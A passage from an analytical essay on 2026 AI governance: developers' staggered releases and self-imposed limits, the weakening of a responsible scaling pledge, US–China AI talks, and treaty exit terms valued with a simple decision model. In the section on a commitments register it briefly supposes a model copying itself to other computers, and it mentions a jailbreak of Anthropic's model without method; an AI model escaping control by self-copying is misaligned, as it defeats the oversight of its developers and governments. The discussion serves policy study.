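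But the first question favours the developer's side of the June dispute. Anthropic had argued that the jailbreak hardly mattered because other models could do the same things, and a jailbreak like that gets a low score for capability gain. An official who cares about the total amount of help available to attackers, or who takes any bypass as evidence of weak safeguards, would concede part of the argument by accepting the scale. Anthropic expects to revise the draft as more partners comment, and a government seems most likely to contest the weight given to the first question.

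### OpenAI's staggered release

OpenAI agreed to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 before anyone ordered it to. The executive order of 2 June asked only for voluntary reviews of up to 30 days, so without an agreement OpenAI was legally free to release the model. In the date model, a regulator without a veto or money gets very little delay from a developer that thinks the risk is low.

OpenAI may have expected a different default from the legal one. When it released GPT-5.6 to approved partners on 26 June, its closest rival's best public model had been off the market for two weeks. In the date model, even a small chance of similar treatment greatly increases the delay a developer would accept. If a developer with a 2% risk estimate thinks there is a 10% chance that refusing a delay will lead to a permanent block, the value of refusing falls from 0.80 to 0.72, and the longest delay it would accept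 rises from about nine months to 2.8 years. A government might therefore get a delay from one company just by having recently shown what it could do to another.

The two sides may not have disagreed about the risk. The government cited the model's advanced capabilities, and on 30 June the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, compared the most advanced AI models to nuclear weapons. OpenAI's recorded objection was to the procedure. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that OpenAI didn't believe "this kind of government access process should become the long-term default". OpenAI may have thought the caution reasonable and still disliked having officials choose its customers. Waiting may also have done OpenAI little harm, since Fable 5 wasn't available to take those customers.

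### Limits that developers set for themselves

Anthropic voluntarily limited its first release of Mythos because it considered the model's hacking abilities too dangerous for wider access. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave access only to a group of key partners so that they could secure important software. In the model by Guerreiro and colleagues, a small trial only produces information, but Glasswing partners could also use Mythos to repair vulnerabilities before attackers had anything similar. The limited release itself could therefore make a later one safer.

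A developer worried about the risk would probably do this, but so would one that wants a reputation for caution or wants to advertise how powerful its model is. The same doubt applies to Anthropic's six-week training delay.

Mythos became part of the June dispute even though access to it was restricted, partly because officials worried about who the partners were. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that the government objected to Anthropic giving Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. In Guerreiro and colleagues' model, the danger depends on how many people use a system, and every user is alike. Espionage risk depends much more on who the users are, so a regulator concerned about it would want to approve the users as well as limit their number. The US government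 did both when it attached a list of permitted organisations to its letter of 26 June.

Mythos 5 therefore returned before Fable 5, although it had fewer safeguards. That resembles a limited trial followed by a wider release, but the government cleared Fable 5 only four days later, which left little time to learn from the smaller group.

Developers have also made if-then commitments to themselves. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) describes how Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each set levels of dangerous capability that trigger stricter safeguards, and committed to halt or withhold deployment if the safeguards aren't ready. No other party gave anything in return for these commitments, so none has an obvious right to demand a payment or a concession when a developer changes them.

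Mengesha notes that Anthropic can lower its required safeguards if another developer passes a capability threshold without them, and regards this provision as a relaxation of Anthropic's commitment, even though it is transparent. Anthropic's revised Responsible Scaling Policy of February 2026 went further and dropped the pledge to pause development whenever adequate safeguards were missing. Under the revised policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

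The change fits the prediction that a conditional promise becomes harder to keep as the condition gets closer. But a developer that is as worried as before could also rewrite its promise if it came to believe its rivals would carry on regardless. In the models of racing, a pause by one firm often removes little of the danger. Anthropic tied the new promise to its lead over competitors, which supports the second explanation, though both could be true.

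Mengesha proposes that a public authority keep a register of such promises. Developers, cloud companies and government agencies would each file a plan for a specified scenario, and could forfeit a bond if they failed to act. They wouldn't have to agree on how likely the scenario was. A developer that thought a model would almost certainly never copy itself to other computers could still file a plan for that event, and its low estimate should make the bond seem cheap. But Mengesha expects firms to resist, because vague plans preserve their bargaining power with regulators and competitors.

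### What Washington and Beijing could agree on

In September 2026 the United States and China set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical except that the Americans call the technology "super intelligence". The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that before the two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the countries would use the dialogue to share testing methods and create a direct alert channel for serious incidents.

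At the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November, the presidents also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent says that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, but also that AI shouldn't act autonomously in "major military actions", which is a much narrower limit. No written statement from the talks shows which version is correct, because none included the agreement, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out.

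Neither president gave a probability of harm, and their statements are compatible with a wide range of estimates. Donald Trump called the technology "almost completely good" with "some bad elements", and he opposes "any form of globalist regulation". According to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi Jinping told Trump that the two countries should prevent security risks and "ensure that AI remains under human control".

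The terms impose little on either country. Both can go on developing AI, as they would have without the deal. The published terms don't delay a training run or a release, and a government would probably want a human involved in starting a major military operation anyway. When Conitzer's game is extended to players with different estimates of the risk, a player who sees little danger prefers a race to mutual restraint, so one would expect a narrow deal if either government has a low estimate.

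Two frightened governments that don't trust each other might also be expected to act this way. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips in foreign data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Bessent argued that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. A government that is sure its rival will go ahead may race however worried it is, so the record doesn't show whether the governments are racing because they think the risk is low or because they distrust each other.

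The testing methods may be the most useful part. Two governments that share them could later agree to limit development depending on test results, which is impossible while each doubts what the other's tests measure. They would also need to decide what to test for. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a research institute in Washington, told VOA that there are still too few concrete scenarios for how an AI error could start or escalate a war.

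### Treaties that a less worried state might sign

Proposals for international limits would require much more. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China stop progress towards AI that is far better than people at all thinking tasks. The coalition would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ computing operations, a limit that several existing models had already exceeded. It would approve and monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, restrict some research, and ban holdings equivalent to more than 16 advanced H100 chips outside monitored facilities. The halt would last until developers could proceed safely, which might take decades.

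Their main argument is that many experts see around a 10% chance of human extinction from AI, and that governments routinely take strict precautions against far smaller dangers. That argument could also persuade a state with a 2% estimate, if it thinks the loss is large enough. In the date model, the halt is equivalent to a delayed release. If the loss is ten times the benefit, a state with that estimate would much rather go ahead today than wait ten years. It would prefer to wait if it thought the loss was more than about 32 times the benefit, and many people would put extinction well above that.

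For a state that accepts the smaller loss, the terms for leaving matter a great deal. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, studies when such a treaty should relax its limits. Past treaties on weapons and the environment give little guidance. None of those that Finke surveys lists conditions under which the whole treaty ends, and most of their exit rules deal with a state that wants to leave early. Finke considers several possibilities:

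- **No exit terms.** Under the general law of treaties, the limits then usually last until every party agrees to end them.
- **A fixed term.** The parties hold a conference when it expires and vote on whether to extend it. This is easy to verify, but developers who expect the limits to lapse can spend the last months preparing to race.
- **Withdrawal with notice.** A state may have to name an extraordinary event that justifies leaving. Finke suggests four months' notice, because that is the fastest anyone has built a data centre for frontier models, and the remaining parties need time to respond.
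- **Proof of progress.** The limits rise when an expert council is satisfied, or when researchers have solved an agreed list of safety problems.

The date model gives a rough idea of what these terms are worth. The table below assumes that without the treaty, development goes ahead today, and that the parties have the same estimates, benefit and loss as the original developer and regulator.

| Exit terms | Length of the halt | Value at a 2% estimate | Value at a 20% estimate |
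|---|---|---|---|
| No treaty | None | 0.80 | −1.00 |
| Free withdrawal with notice | 4 months | 0.80 | −0.67 |
| Fixed term | 3 years | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| Proof of progress, which takes ten years | 10 years | 0.37 | 0.36 |

The less worried state can sign a treaty with free withdrawal because it loses nothing. It would give notice on the first day, so the more worried state gets only four months of safety. A three-year term looks much more promising. The less worried state loses 0.09 and the more worried state gains 1.41, so a modest concession on trade or chips could make up for the loss. If they wait for proof of progress instead, the less worried state loses 0.43, and the more worried state gains slightly less than it would from the three-year term.

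Finke recommends limits that hold for a fixed period, after which a new organisation, set up at the start, would specify the conditions for relaxing them. States could withdraw only in extraordinary circumstances, such as an outsider acquiring enough chips to catch up. A state with a low risk estimate could accept the fixed period, because it can calculate what it would give up. It might refuse the second stage, because it would be agreeing to conditions that nobody has written yet. Finke acknowledges a similar problem with expert councils, which might be more or less cautious than the states that appointed them.

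Finke ranks the options on the assumption that the signatories share a strong belief in the danger, comparable to the fear of nuclear war in the 1960s. John F. Kennedy reportedly put the chance of the Cuban missile crisis leading to nuclear war at one in three or higher, and states in that period accepted inspections they would otherwise have considered intrusive. Finke thinks states willing to negotiate an AI treaty would probably share such a belief. The US–China dialogue shows that governments will at least talk without describing the danger in such strong terms. For states with weaker beliefs, Finke expects sovereignty, easy verification and precedent to matter more, and these favour a fixed term.

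Scher and colleagues hope that some states will join for other reasons, such as fear of mass unemployment, misuse or a destabilised balance of power. These reasons widen the group of possible signatories but make it harder to negotiate when the treaty ends. A state that joined to protect jobs will want to leave once its economy has adjusted, even if safety researchers have made no progress. States that joined to prevent extinction will want it to stay.
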